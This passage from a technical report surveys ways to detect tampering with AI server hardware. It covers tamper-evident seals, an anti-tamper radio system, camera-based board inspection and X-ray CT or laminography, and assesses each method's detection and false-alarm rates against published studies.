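Johnston still recommends seals, provided people use them carefully. About 60 percent of the team's attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and check the seals. Inspectors should compare the seal on the crate with an unused one of the same model, which few of them do. They should know the likely attacks on that model and practice on seals that have already been attacked. The buyer and sender should guard their unused seals and destroy the used ones, which can supply parts for counterfeits. Checking the whole container is also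 worthwhile, since its walls may be easier to get through and repair than the seal.

The 60 percent is the share of attacks for which the team knew an inexpensive countermeasure. Johnston does not report how much these habits raised detection in practice, and the evidence that they work is mostly the team's own experience. The habits are also uncommon. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) states that users almost never adopt the simple changes that would improve a seal.

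The team also designed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret when they are closed and erase it when they are first opened. A conventional seal, by contrast, has to preserve evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the damage or fit a new seal.

One prototype, the Time Trap, goes inside the container and uses about $8 of parts. It computes a new two-letter code every minute from a secret key. When its sensor detects light, it erases the key and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. The sender can check whether the code matches the time the buyer opened the crate. An intruder who opened the crate earlier has seen only the earlier code, and has a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the later one. The device would suit a crate of servers, though Johnston and Warner list remaining problems, including battery life, false alarms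 and ways of getting past the sensors.

### Anti-Tamper Radio

Staat and colleagues wanted to protect a whole server with coverage closer to that of a mesh, but without wrapping anything around it. Their system uses two antennas inside a closed metal case. One sends a radio signal, which reflects off the walls, boards and cables, and the other receives the combined reflections. Inserting a piece of metal or moving a cable changes some of the signal's paths, which changes the received signal.

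While the machine is still in trusted hands, the system stores a reference response, which is the signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz (GHz). It then records 300 more responses during normal operation and discards the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuate most. After that it keeps measuring and compares each new response with the reference. If *a* is the new strength at one frequency and *b* is the stored strength, the difference is:

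*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

*d* is 0 when the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. Doubling the strength gives 0.2 whether the original signal was strong or weak, so weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The system averages *d* over the remaining frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

To test this, a robot pushed metal needles through small holes in the lid, imitating an attacker who probes a circuit. The smallest intrusion the system reliably detected was a needle 0.1 mm thick inserted 16 mm into an empty aluminum box. A more realistic test used a running Dell PowerEdge 2850, an air-cooled server about 9 cm high. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep at 117 positions while the processor load varied. With a laboratory analyzer, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions,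 depending on the time. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

Neither case produced false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold high enough to accept every response from the untouched server during the test. A larger fluctuation on an eleventh day might have triggered one. They also left out 53 of the lid's 170 usable holes, mostly because the antennas barely covered that part of the server. If the system had missed every needle there, the analyzer's detection rate over all the usable holes would have been about 67 percent, compared with at least 97 percent for the 117 positions tested. More antennas could cover the rest of the lid.

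Sensitivity is also poor within about a quarter of a wavelength of the metal walls, roughly 1 to 4 cm at these frequencies. Staat and colleagues expect this to include the underside of the main board. This is a problem for detecting implants, which can be a millimeter or two across and lie flat on a board. The needle tests represent someone reaching into the case, so they do not show that the system would detect a tiny chip left inside after the lid was closed.

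The system is therefore most convincing if it is running when an intruder opens the case. To run during shipping, it would need a battery that lasts the whole journey, and the buyer would have to treat any loss of power as possible tampering. Staat and colleagues did not test the system under the cold, humidity, vibration and shocks of transport, which could all change its response and cause false alarms.

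### Fans and temperature

In the Dell server, the response changed sharply when the power-supply fans started and again when the main fans did. It also rose and fell with the processor load, which changed the processor's temperature by more than 20°C. Discarding the unstable frequencies removed much of this disturbance.

That remedy is less useful for a system that starts with only a narrow band of frequencies. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) used a 20 MHz band in a desktop computer, because transmitting across 7 GHz could conflict with radio regulations. They added a reflector with 64 switchable elements, which changes how the waves travel inside the case, and tuned it to reduce the fluctuations caused by a running fan. The table gives their results for a 0.3 mm needle inserted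 20 mm deep at 250 positions. The untuned figures are averages over 50 random reflector settings.

| Reflector | Fan during test | Threshold set with fan | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Off | Off | 0% | 76% |
| Untuned | On | Off | 83% | 93% |
| Untuned | On | On | 0% | 23% |
| Tuned | Off | Off | 0% | 75% |
| Tuned | On | Off | 2.4% | 80% |
| Tuned | On | On | 0% | 77% |

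With the untuned reflector, one fan made the narrowband system almost useless at either threshold. Tuning removed most of the fan's effect, but the system still missed at least a fifth of the needles. Even the 2.4 percent false alarm rate would be too high for continuous monitoring, because a system that measured every few seconds would raise a false alarm every few minutes.

An attacker with a replica of the machine could learn how an intrusion changes the response and transmit a signal that cancels the change. Switching the reflector between secret settings makes that signal much harder to predict.

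### Liquid cooling and routine servicing

Neither radio study included a liquid-cooled machine. A fully liquid-cooled tray has few or no fans, which removes one of the main disturbances. But water-based coolant absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, and cold plates shield what is underneath. When Staat and colleagues put an absorbing mat in their aluminum box, they could still detect the needle at every position, but by a smaller margin. The amount of coolant probably matters too. If the factory records the reference with coolant in the tray and then drains the coolant for shipping, the response on arrival may not match.

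Servicing affects every method in this section, because it can break seals and make the stored photographs and radio reference out of date. Technicians open machines to replace failed parts, and in liquid-cooled racks they may also disconnect coolant lines. After each visit, someone has to apply new seals and update the records. The radio system is more convenient than a mesh after servicing, because the owner can close the case and store a new reference. But that reference will include anything the technician added, so someone has to inspect the machine before recording it. Spare trays need their own arrival check, even if they come years after the rack.

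### Tampering before the seal goes on

Seals can provide evidence only about what happens after they are applied. Like other factory records, they do not help against seeding, because a machine altered during assembly will still match its seals, photographs and radio response on arrival. Corrupt staff at a seal factory could make genuine-looking duplicates, which would also defeat the check for interdiction.

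Sealing parts earlier helps a little. If the GPU maker seals each module's packaging, the server manufacturer can check whether anyone opened it between the two factories. But the manufacturer has to break that seal to install the module, so the buyer never sees it. To find an implant added at either factory, the buyer has to examine the boards.

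## Inspecting the board surface with cameras and machine vision

A camera is usually the cheapest way to examine the boards. It captures every exposed part on one side of a board at once, works with the power off and does not touch the hardware. Hudson's chip and Elkins's chip were both in plain view, so an inspector with a sharp photograph and a good reference to compare it with would probably have noticed either one.

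The inspector photographs both sides of each board, aligns the photographs with the reference images, and looks for new, missing or different parts. Machine vision, meaning software that interprets images, can do much of the comparison, but a reflection or a slight change of camera angle can alter more of the picture than a small implant does.

### Uncovering the board

The inspector first needs a clear view of the board. Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues (2022) point out in *FPIC*, a paper on a collection of board photographs, that heat sinks, stickers and plug-in boards make tampering easier because an attacker can hide an added part under them. They recommend removing stickers and plug-in boards before photographing, and using X-rays where something has to stay on.

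In a GPU server, the cooling hardware covers the most valuable chips, and removing it is slow and risky. A technician has to lift the heat sink or cold plate without bending the module, clean off the old heat-conducting material, and apply new material before refitting the hardware. Uneven pressure can crack a chip, and badly applied material can make it overheat later. In a liquid-cooled tray, the technician also has to check for leaks afterwards.

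Server makers do not appear to publish how long this takes or how often it causes damage. If it took an hour per GPU, an eight-GPU server would take one working day and a Vera Rubin rack about nine days. The machines would then need testing under full load before anyone could rely on them.

Warranty terms vary, but a manufacturer may well refuse to replace a module that the customer broke while dismantling it. The buyer should get written permission first, or pay the vendor to send a technician and watch the technician do the work. Dismantling can also leave scratches and residue that a later inspector could mistake for tampering, so someone should photograph the machine before and after.

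Most buyers are better off asking the vendor for factory photographs of the uncovered boards and dismantling only a few delivered machines. To catch changes made in transit, the inspector still has to photograph whatever is accessible on arrival, which often includes the area around the BMC and its flash memory. Photographing the underside requires taking the board out of its case.

### Lighting, resolution and stitching

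Jessurun and colleagues mounted a good digital camera above each board and used a two-second exposure to reduce noise. Whenever they moved the camera or changed the zoom, they photographed a card of standard colors, which lets software correct for changes in lighting. Shiny parts and protective coatings cause glare, but a polarizing filter removes much of it.

In *FICS-PCB*, Lu, Mehta and colleagues trained several programs to tell resistors from capacitors in microscope images, then tested them on images taken under brighter light. The accuracy of a program that relied on color fell by 59.9 percent, while that of Inception-v3, a deep neural network, fell by only 4.7 percent. Inception-v3 lost 2.9 percent when the magnification changed and 4 percent when the images came from a different type of camera. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the programs could detect tampering.

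The inspector also needs images with high enough resolution. Lu and colleagues' ordinary camera recorded 118 pixels per centimeter, so the resistor Hudson replaced would be about 14 pixels long in its images. Their microscope recorded 462 to 921 pixels per centimeter, so the same resistor would be 55 to 111 pixels long.

Capturing that detail takes many images. At the microscope's image size and 10 percent overlap, a board 50 cm square would need about 340 images per side at the lowest magnification and nearly 1,400 at the highest. Software can stitch them into one picture, but Jessurun and colleagues warn that stitching can warp the picture and add noise along the joins. They used single photographs and accepted lower resolution on large boards. An inspector who needs the detail could skip the stitching and compare each small image with the matching part of the reference.

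### Aligning and subtracting images

*ChangeChip* (Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren, 2021) describes a program that compares a photograph of a board with one of a golden sample. The program finds distinctive points in both photographs, such as the corners of parts, and pairs up similar ones. If a point's second-best match is almost as good as its best, the program discards the pair as unreliable. It uses the remaining pairs to work out how to shift, rotate and stretch one photograph to fit the other, and then evens out the brightness.

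The next step is pixel differencing, which subtracts one photograph from the other. The result is close to zero where the boards match, and an added part appears as a patch of large differences. This method suits a search for implants because it needs only one reference image and no information about what an implant looks like.

However, *PCB-MC* (2026), a paper on finding missing components, notes that differencing is highly sensitive to misalignment and changes in lighting. Better alignment does not fully solve this, because the software treats the board as flat. A tall capacitor photographed from a slightly different angle shows a different side, which the software can flag as a change. Fridman and colleagues therefore recommend taking both photographs with the same equipment in the same position.

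Their program also reduces noise by comparing squares of 5 by 5 pixels instead of single pixels. It sorts the pixels into 16 groups by how they differ and discards the groups that changed least. The researchers tested it on 20 pairs of images, 18 of photographs and two of X-rays. It flagged 87 percent of the pixels that had changed, and 80 percent of the pixels it flagged had actually changed.

Fridman and colleagues report that the program marked every altered object, with significant noise in only one pair. But the alterations represented manufacturing defects, such as missing or misaligned parts, not implants. Every pair contained a change, so the test could not measure the false alarm rate on unaltered boards.

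### Learning what a normal board looks like

Software trained on many photographs of a genuine board can learn which variations are harmless. *Image-Based Detection of Modifications in PCBs with Deep Convolutional Autoencoders* (de Oliveira, Nassu and Wehrmeister, 2022) describes such a method for gas pumps. In countries such as Brazil and India, fraudsters add chips to a pump's circuit board so that the pump displays more fuel than it delivers. They can switch the fraud off by remote control during an inspection, so testing the pump may not expose it. Inspectors instead compare the board with an approved design or sample. As with servers, there are too many possible alterations to list in advance.

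The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The researchers trained it only on photographs of the unaltered board, so it rebuilds anything else poorly. If a photograph contains an added chip, the rebuilt image either omits the chip or shows a smudge in its place. The software then looks for differences between the two images.

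Subtracting pixels at this stage produced false alarms around edges and shadows. The researchers instead used a second neural network to extract shapes and other larger features from both images, then compared those features. This makes the method more robust, but it can miss a change that affects only a few isolated pixels.

The researchers divided the board into 12 overlapping regions and trained a separate autoencoder for each, using 1,518 photographs. Six of the regions had chips or wires added in some test photographs, and each of these six was tested on 55 photographs that showed alterations and 55 that did not. In four of the six, the scores separated the two groups perfectly. The method was least accurate at outlining a thin jumper wire, the smallest alteration.

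These are good results for photographs taken without controlled lighting or a fixed camera, but the photographs appear to show one physical board. If so, the experiment tested changes in light and angle but not manufacturing variation, such as a capacitor from another supplier. The researchers also set the scale for their scores using altered photographs, which an inspector looking for an unknown implant would not have. A server manufacturer could account for manufacturing variation by training on hundreds of units from the production line.

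### Finding parts and reading their markings

Software can also look for individual parts using a component detector, a neural network trained on labeled examples to draw a box around each part and identify its type. The inspector can then compare the list of parts and positions with the reference or the bill of materials. A detector handles small shifts better than pixel differencing and is well suited to finding missing parts. De Oliveira and colleagues warn that it may miss an added part unlike those it was trained on, which is a serious weakness in a search for implants.

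Even people find some parts hard to identify. Jessurun and colleagues show a thermistor, two inductors, a ferrite bead and a capacitor that all look similar. Their labelers therefore relied on the codes printed on the board, such as R201 for a resistor. On crowded boards these codes may be some distance from their parts or run together, which causes errors in text-recognition software. The codes also don't always match the parts. The researchers found a capacitor next to a code for a resistor, which could result from a printing mistake, a design mistake or the wrong part being installed.

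The software can read the part number on the package of larger chips. This catches careless substitutions, but an attacker can print the correct number on a replacement. Many small capacitors have no markings to read.

*Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning* (Weiss, 2025) describes a system that combines a component detector with software that outlines each part and its solder pads. Weiss works for Cybord, which develops this kind of inspection. The system learns normal variation from 20 to 100 reference boards. On production boards, it flagged a chip soldered on top of another and a wire added after manufacture, either of which could be tampering.

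It also flagged a crystal oscillator from a different manufacturer and a Vishay part that the factory had recorded as Panasonic because the supplier had mislabeled it. The system can evidently detect small substitutions, but the inspector will need the list of approved parts to interpret its alarms.

### Measuring height

A height map helps where a photograph is ambiguous. In structured light imaging, a projector casts a pattern onto the board, and a camera records how raised parts distort it. Software then calculates each point's height from the distortion. According to Mehta and colleagues, this method can model a whole board in minutes at resolutions as fine as 2.5 micrometers. Laser or white-light interferometry, which measures height from reflected light, reaches about 2 micrometers, but the equipment costs $20,000 to $50,000.

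Height maps are particularly useful for finding a chip stacked on another, a part on pads that should be empty, or a package that sits at an angle after resoldering. They can also show dark parts on a dark board, which are hard to see in a photograph. But they cannot show part numbers or distinguish a replacement from an original with the same dimensions, so inspectors also need photographs.

Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that used three-dimensional shape to classify 4,840 components without error. That work also tested recognition, so it does not show how often height measurement would find an implant.

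### How factory inspection differs

Many factories have automated optical inspection machines on their production lines. Engineers program these machines to check each expected part, for example whether it is present and the right way round. This works well for common assembly mistakes, but the machine may miss a chip added in an empty area because it has no rule for that area. Weiss reports that the chip soldered on top of another had passed standard optical inspection.

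Inspection systems based on rigid rules also often have high false positive rates, according to Griffanti's (2026) master's thesis on factory inspection. A factory has a reason to loosen the rules, since each false alarm delays a good board. But someone looking for implants needs to check the whole surface and investigate anything unfamiliar, even if the board works normally.

Weiss's software searches for implants in the images these machines already take, and processes a board in less than a second. A manufacturer could therefore use it without buying more cameras.

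### Tests on added and substituted parts

The largest image collections include no tampering tests. FICS-PCB has 9,912 images of 31 boards from devices such as hard drives, monitors and audio amplifiers. Many of its 77,347 component labels are repeats of the same parts under different light or magnification, and Jessurun and colleagues count only 6,865 distinct components. Their own collection, FPIC, has 261 images of 93 boards and more than 71,000 labels for components and text. The University of Florida's *FICS PCB Image Collection (FPIC)* download page lists servers among the sources. These collections are useful for training component detectors, but a high score on them does not measure how often a detector would find implants.

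A few researchers have run tests on altered boards or images. Kulkarni and Xu (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach in Optical Inspection to Detect Hidden Hardware Trojans*, used graphics software to draw rectangular "chips" onto existing board images. Piliposyan and Khursheed (2022), in *Computer Vision for Hardware Trojan Detection on a PCB*, trained a network to find added components. *Investigation into Detection of Hardware Trojans on Printed Circuit Boards* (Piliposyan, 2023) gives results by size. The table compares these studies with the gas-pump experiment and Weiss's system.

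| Study | What the images showed | Tampering | Tampering found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Oliveira and colleagues | A gas-pump board | Chips and wires added by hand | All, in 4 of 6 regions at the best threshold | None in those 4 regions at that threshold |
| Kulkarni and Xu | Bare boards | Rectangles drawn on the images | 21 of 24 | 0 of 177 |
| Piliposyan | Boards in a photographic tent | Added parts of 4 mm² and larger | 95.6% average accuracy | Combined with misses in the accuracy figure |
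| Weiss | Production and scrap boards | Added, missing and swapped parts | Over 99% | Under 0.5% |

Kulkarni and Xu report an accuracy of 98.5 percent, but most of their test images contained no Trojan, and the software missed one Trojan in eight. The task was also easier than a real inspection, because an assembled server board has thousands of genuine rectangular components. Lu and colleagues describe the original image collection as showing bare boards, so the software only had to distinguish the rectangles representing Trojans from blotches and thin lines left by defects and normal variation.

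Piliposyan's network is trained to tell whether two images match. Its accuracy was 95.1 percent for the smallest implants and 96.1 percent for those larger than 280 mm². A 4 mm² implant would be a 2 mm square, about the size of the chip Hudson used. Accuracy barely improved with size, which suggests that most of the mistakes had other causes, perhaps lighting or alignment. A smaller implant, the size of the resistor Hudson replaced, could still be much harder to find.

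Weiss's figures are the best, but the paper does not give the number of anomalies tested or say whether the rates apply to parts or boards. If they apply to parts, a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would mean 85 false alarms on a Vera Rubin unit with 17,000 components. The component detector found only 96 percent of components on clean boards and 89 percent on dirty scrap boards. The system could catch over 99 percent of anomalies only if later stages made up for the parts the detector missed, or if the anomalies were easier to see than ordinary components.

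*An Automated Framework for Board-level* (2020) notes that researchers often test detection methods on Trojans they designed themselves, which may be easier to find than Trojans designed to escape existing inspection. If the researchers do not publish the designs, nobody can try another method on the same Trojans.

None of these experiments used an AI server board. The number of copper layers should matter little, because a camera sees only the surface. The number and density of parts matter much more, because an extra capacitor among hundreds of similar ones is harder to notice than an extra chip on a sparse gas-pump board. Dividing the board into regions should help, since each region can have its own reference and enough pixels to show small parts. The approach is therefore plausible for server boards, but its detection and false alarm rates on them are unknown.

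### What the camera cannot see

An attacker can hide changes from a camera by making them under a component. De Oliveira and colleagues report that gas-pump fraudsters sometimes remove a chip, make changes underneath and solder it back. On a server board, the space under a large BGA package could hide an altered trace or perhaps a very thin part. Hiding things under a metal shield is easier, as Elkins suggested, and an inspector may have to unsolder the shield to look inside.

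Fraudsters also replace memory chips with others that look the same. A camera cannot tell whether a memory chip's contents have been altered, or whether the circuit has been changed inside a package with the right shape and markings. Small passive parts, such as resistors and capacitors, pose a similar problem. If an attacker could build Hudson's circuit at the size he estimated, it might fit inside an ordinary-looking resistor, and the photograph would still match the reference.

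Soldering sometimes leaves visible traces, such as residue, a change in the solder's shine or a part slightly out of position. These traces are a reason to look more closely, but hand repairs at the factory can leave them too, and a careful attacker can clean them up.

Cameras also cannot see changes to the inner copper layers, except where an added via reaches an uncovered part of the surface. For example, a new inner-layer trace between two existing vias makes no visible change to the surface.

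## Looking inside the board with X-rays and computed tomography

X-rays pass easily through the glass fiber and plastic of a circuit board and less easily through its metal. An X-ray image can therefore show most of what a camera misses, including the inner copper layers, the solder joints under a BGA package and the inside of a shielding can. The main limitation is that an X-ray machine can show a small area in fine detail or a large area coarsely, and AI server boards are large, thick and crowded with dense parts.

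### How an X-ray image forms

A source sends X-rays through the board to a detector on the other side, and each material along the way absorbs some of them. Guo, Shakya and colleagues, in *A New Methodology to Protect PCBs from Non-Destructive Reverse Engineering*, give the standard formula, which simplifies to:

*I* = *I*₀ × e^(−*μt*)

*I*₀ is the intensity of the beam as it enters the material, and *I* is the intensity that remains after a thickness *t*. The coefficient *μ* is higher for dense materials and heavy elements, and for most materials it falls as X-ray energy rises. Losses compound with thickness, so if 1 mm of a material halves the beam, 2 mm leaves a quarter and 10 mm leaves about a thousandth.

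Guo and colleagues calculate that 1.6 mm of silicon, aluminum or copper lets most of the X-rays through, while the same thickness of tungsten or lead blocks almost all of them. Even 0.36 mm of tungsten blocks 95.4 percent. Copper traces stand out against the insulation around them, and solder stands out more. A silicon chip is nearly transparent, so an inspector looking for an added chip will mostly see its solder, metal leads and internal wires.

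The simplest method is two-dimensional radiography, which takes a single picture through the whole board in seconds. But as Mavalankar, Contino and colleagues point out in *A low-cost, high-throughput X-ray scanner for quantitative 3D imaging*, a radiograph combines every depth into one flat image. On a 24-layer board with parts on both sides, an added inner trace would be one faint line among hundreds. Radiographs are more useful for looking under a shield or into a closed component, especially if the inspector can compare them with a radiograph of a golden sample.

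### Computed tomography and flat boards

Computed tomography (CT) shows structures at different depths separately. The machine turns the board in small steps and takes a radiograph at each one. Each pixel of a radiograph records the total absorption along one line through the board. Software sharpens the radiographs, then spreads each pixel's value back along its line. Structures appear where values from many directions reinforce one another. The result is a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels, and the inspector can step down through it slice by slice. Sobolewski, Koblah and Forte report in *A Framework for PCB Design File Reconstruction from X-ray CT Annotations* that a typical scan needs 500 to 1,500 radiographs and takes several hours.

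CT works best on objects that are about equally thick in every direction. If a board is 28 cm wide and 2 mm thick, a face-on ray crosses 2 mm of material, but an edge-on ray crosses 28 cm, and almost none of that ray gets through. Without usable edge-on views, the reconstruction contains streaks and smears.

The board's width also limits magnification. To enlarge a small area, the operator has to bring the board close to the source, and the board's edge would hit it during rotation. *Tilted CT improves X-ray inspection of components that are flat*, published by the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, describes this problem and presents a Nikon machine designed to avoid it.

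### Laminography

Nikon's solution is a form of laminography, which tilts the axis of rotation so that the beam always passes through the face of the board at an angle. Wang, Yu and Liu note in *PSF-Informed Reconstruction* (2026) that the amount of material in the beam then stays about the same throughout the scan. A ray 30 degrees from the perpendicular crosses only 2.3 mm of a 2 mm board. The board can also make a full turn without hitting the source.

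The disadvantage of laminography is poor depth resolution, because the scan never captures the board from the side. Fraunhofer IIS's *Computed laminography* says the result is usually called "2.5D" for this reason. Any three-dimensional image is a sum of wave patterns running in different directions, and a tilted scan does not measure those within a cone around the board's perpendicular. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024) demonstrates the effect of this "missing cone" on a simulated circuit. In a scan of a board, copper from one layer leaves a ghost on the layers above and below.

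*LaminoDiff* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) warns that this leakage can obscure which layer a trace is on, whether a via is continuous and where a via ends. An inspector looking for an unauthorized connection needs to know all three. The researchers tried to remove the leakage with a diffusion model, a neural network that builds an image by removing noise in steps. They trained it on simulated scans of 100 six-layer boards, using simulated full CT scans as the target.

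The researchers then divided each image into copper and background and counted the pixels that matched the true layout. On ten other simulated boards, the diffusion model got 99.78 percent of pixels right, against 22.67 percent for a conventional reconstruction and 99.71 percent for a simpler neural network. On a more complex simulated board, the scores in the same order were 99.27, 83.86 and 98.96 percent. The researchers also scanned three real multilayer boards, taking 360 one-second exposures at a time. The images looked cleaner, but the researchers had no true layout to score them against.

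A thin added trace could fall entirely within the 0.2 percent of pixels that were wrong. A network trained on ordinary boards may also fill gaps with features typical of those boards, which could hide an implant or show one that isn't there. CycleGAN, another network in the same comparison, broke up real traces and added false textures. An inspector who uses such software should keep the conventional reconstruction and check doubtful features against it.

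Laminography seems better for searching a wide board, and full CT for examining a small area that already looks suspicious. Equipment makers disagree about which is better, but each is promoting its own product, and their claims are compatible. Nikon says laminography cut one scan from more than seven hours on an X-ray microscope to less than one. ZEISS, which sells X-ray microscopes, presents a laminography image that shows a defect incorrectly and has streaks spreading from the solder. Its microscopes have magnifying optics at the detector, so a flat sample can sit further from the source, with room to rotate fully.

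### Resolution and field of view

A detector has a fixed number of pixels, so finer detail means a smaller area per scan. In *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography*, Asadizanjani, Shahbazmohamadi and colleagues used a machine with a detector of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. At 49 micrometers per pixel, it covered an area about 5 cm square. At its finest resolution, 0.3 micrometers per pixel, it would cover an area only about 0.3 mm square.

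The researchers first scanned a four-layer board of 10 by 15 cm in six overlapping tiles and stitched the results together. Their table of settings lists 4.23 hours of scanning, but their text gives 4.23 scans per hour. The table must be closer to the truth, since 3,201 exposures of at least 1.2 seconds each take more than an hour. If each tile took 4.23 hours, the small board took about 25 hours.

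Halving the pixel size quadruples the number of tiles and multiplies the data by eight. Each exposure may also take longer, because the detector usually has to sit farther from the source, where it receives fewer X-rays. Sigray (2024), another equipment maker, shows a common compromise, with a motherboard scanned at 26 micrometers and the area around its processor at 11.

### Sandia's scan of a 16-layer board

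Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, scanned a 16-layer board closer in size to those in servers. It measured 11 by 16 inches (28 by 41 cm) and was 0.080 inches (2 mm) thick. In *Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis*, Walker (2022) asked whether such a scan could show that a board matched its design, and whether it could distinguish a counterfeit from a badly made original.

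The team measured annular rings, the copper that remains around a drilled hole. The industry standard for high-reliability boards requires rings at least 25 micrometers wide on inner layers and 50 on outer ones. Walker says checking the 25-micrometer ring requires a resolution of at least 12 to 16 micrometers. The team focused on the area around one large programmable chip, where the holes are densest. At this resolution the board could not make a full turn, presumably for lack of space, so the scan covered only about 275 degrees.

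Sandia's software can overlay an X-ray slice on the corresponding layer of the design files or on a scan of a golden sample. Comparing a slice with the design, the team found a broken trace and at least one ring narrower than 25 micrometers. Etching had removed slightly more material than expected. The pattern was also 25 to 76 micrometers to the left of its place in the design and rotated by about half a degree or more. Some of that offset could have come from the analyst aligning the slice and the design by hand.

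Walker describes the result as poor workmanship, but says the same evidence could easily suggest a suspect or counterfeit board. This ambiguity is slightly less of a problem when searching for implants, because a careless factory often drills off-center but rarely adds a trace that connects two circuits. Walker doesn't report a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

Boards with parts on them are harder to scan. Walker lists image errors such as ghosting, bleed-through and smearing, all caused by dense materials that absorb and scatter X-rays. One cause is beam hardening, in which metal absorbs low-energy X-rays first and the rest of the beam penetrates better. The software does not account for this, so it miscalculates the metal's thickness. In 2022 Sandia was still researching ways to remove these errors automatically.

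Asadizanjani and colleagues had the same difficulty with a six-layer Xilinx development board, where solder and metal ports spoiled the first scan. They removed the parts with a hot air gun and scanned the board again. A buyer can do that to a sample board, but not to a server that has to work afterwards.

### How large a full scan would be

A scan of Walker's whole board, rather than one area, at 12 micrometers per voxel would be about 23,300 voxels wide, 33,900 long and 169 deep, or about 130 billion voxels in total. At 16 bits per voxel, that is about 270 gigabytes (GB) of data.

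A detector 3,000 pixels wide would cover 36 mm at a time, so the board would need 96 tiles, eight across and 12 along. This calculation assumes a square detector and no overlap between tiles. With the 15 percent overlap that Asadizanjani and colleagues used as a minimum, the board would need 126 tiles. The calculation also leaves out voxels for the parts above and below the board, and it treats voxel size as resolution, although resolving a 12-micrometer feature usually requires smaller voxels. With 6-micrometer voxels, the image would be eight times as large.

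The next table applies the same calculation to two AI server boards. Their dimensions are illustrative assumptions, not NVIDIA's figures.

| Board | Dimensions | Voxels | Image size | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker's 16-layer board | 279 × 406 × 2 mm | 130 billion | 270 GB | 96 |
| Baseboard for eight GPUs | 400 × 600 × 3 mm | 420 billion | 830 GB | 204 |
| Midplane | 400 × 100 × 6 mm | 140 billion | 280 GB | 36 |

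Storage is manageable, even though the radiographs take up more space than the finished image. At 1,500 radiographs per tile, Walker's board would produce about 2.6 terabytes of them. Scanning time is the greater problem. At one hour per tile, Walker's board would take four days and the baseboard eight and a half. At 4.23 hours per tile, Walker's board would take 17 days and the baseboard 36.

The midplane has the fewest tiles but may be the hardest to scan because it is thick. If 16 layers let half the beam through and every layer absorbs equally, a 24-layer board would let about 35 percent through and a 104-layer midplane about 1 percent. Asadizanjani and colleagues aimed for 20 to 35 percent transmission. The operator could use higher-energy X-rays, but copper would then stand out less from the insulation. The layers would also be closer together, at an average spacing of 58 micrometers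 (fewer than five voxels), which leaves little margin for the depth blur of laminography.

Results from six-layer test boards should carry over fairly well to a 24-layer switch board, although scanning the switch board would take a long time. They may not carry over to a midplane. Most inspectors would do better to scan a few areas at high resolution, such as those around the BMC, its flash memory and the debugging ports, and to rely on coarser images elsewhere, although those could miss a thin added trace.

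### From images to a connection list

No one could check hundreds of billions of voxels by eye, so researchers, many of them at the University of Florida, have tried to automate the work. Software first assigns slices of the scan to layers of the board, then finds the vias and traces, and finally works out which points they connect. The inspector could compare the resulting list of connections with the one in the design files.

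Most of these studies score accuracy by overlap. They divide the area that both the software and a human labeler marked as copper by the area that at least one of them marked. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

Botero, Koblah and colleagues, in *Automated Via Detection for PCB Reverse Engineering*, looked for circles in each slice and eliminated those that broke design rules or lacked a via's typical brightness. This worked best when the program was given the via sizes in advance. Koblah, Botero and colleagues, in *Via Modeling on X-Ray Images of Printed Circuit Boards Through Deep Learning*, tried a neural network that did not need the sizes and took one to three minutes per image. Sobolewski and colleagues later described the network's results as comparable to or better than the older method's, but its overlap score was lower on every layer of the test board.

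In *Synthetic Data for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Phoulady, Choi and colleagues trained two networks on 20,000 computer-drawn images to avoid labeling images by hand. They added noise copied from a real X-ray machine to the drawn images, then tested the networks on 20 real ones.

| Study | What it examined | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadizanjani and colleagues | Six-layer Xilinx board, parts removed | Traces and vias on all layers | Layouts shown, no accuracy score |
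| Botero and colleagues | Six-layer test board and a commercial board | Vias | Overlap of up to 0.886 |
| Koblah and colleagues | The same two types of board; the test board was 15 mm square | Vias | Overlap of 0.63 to 0.73 on the test board |
| Phoulady and colleagues | 20 real images, including one of an area 13.5 mm square | Traces and junctions | Overlap of 0.924 and 0.937 |
| Sobolewski and colleagues | Three layers of one test board | Design file from hand-labeled images | 38 traces correct on the first layer; errors on short ones |

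The overlap score of 0.92 measures how well the traces match in area, not whether the connections are correct. Slightly misjudging the edge of every trace lowers the score, even though the circuit stays the same. A false gap one pixel wide breaks a connection but barely affects the score. None of these studies reports what share of the connections its software recovered from a board with many layers and its parts in place. Botero and colleagues call full reverse engineering for security checks impractical with the methods of the time, and later studies automate only some of the missing steps.

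Software designed to reproduce a board can also be poorly suited to finding tampering. Sobolewski and colleagues' program rotates traces to the nearest multiple of 45 degrees, makes every via round and assumes each one runs through the whole board. It also joins loose trace ends to a nearby pad or via. These assumptions are sensible for an untampered board, but they could erase the irregularities an inspector is looking for. For example, the program would misrepresent an unauthorized via between two inner layers.

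An inspector who has the design files or a scan of a golden sample may not need the connection list. Comparing each slice directly with either reference, as Sandia did with design files, would show extra copper without identifying every trace. The software would still need to align the images and ignore normal differences in etching and drilling.

### Factory X-ray machines

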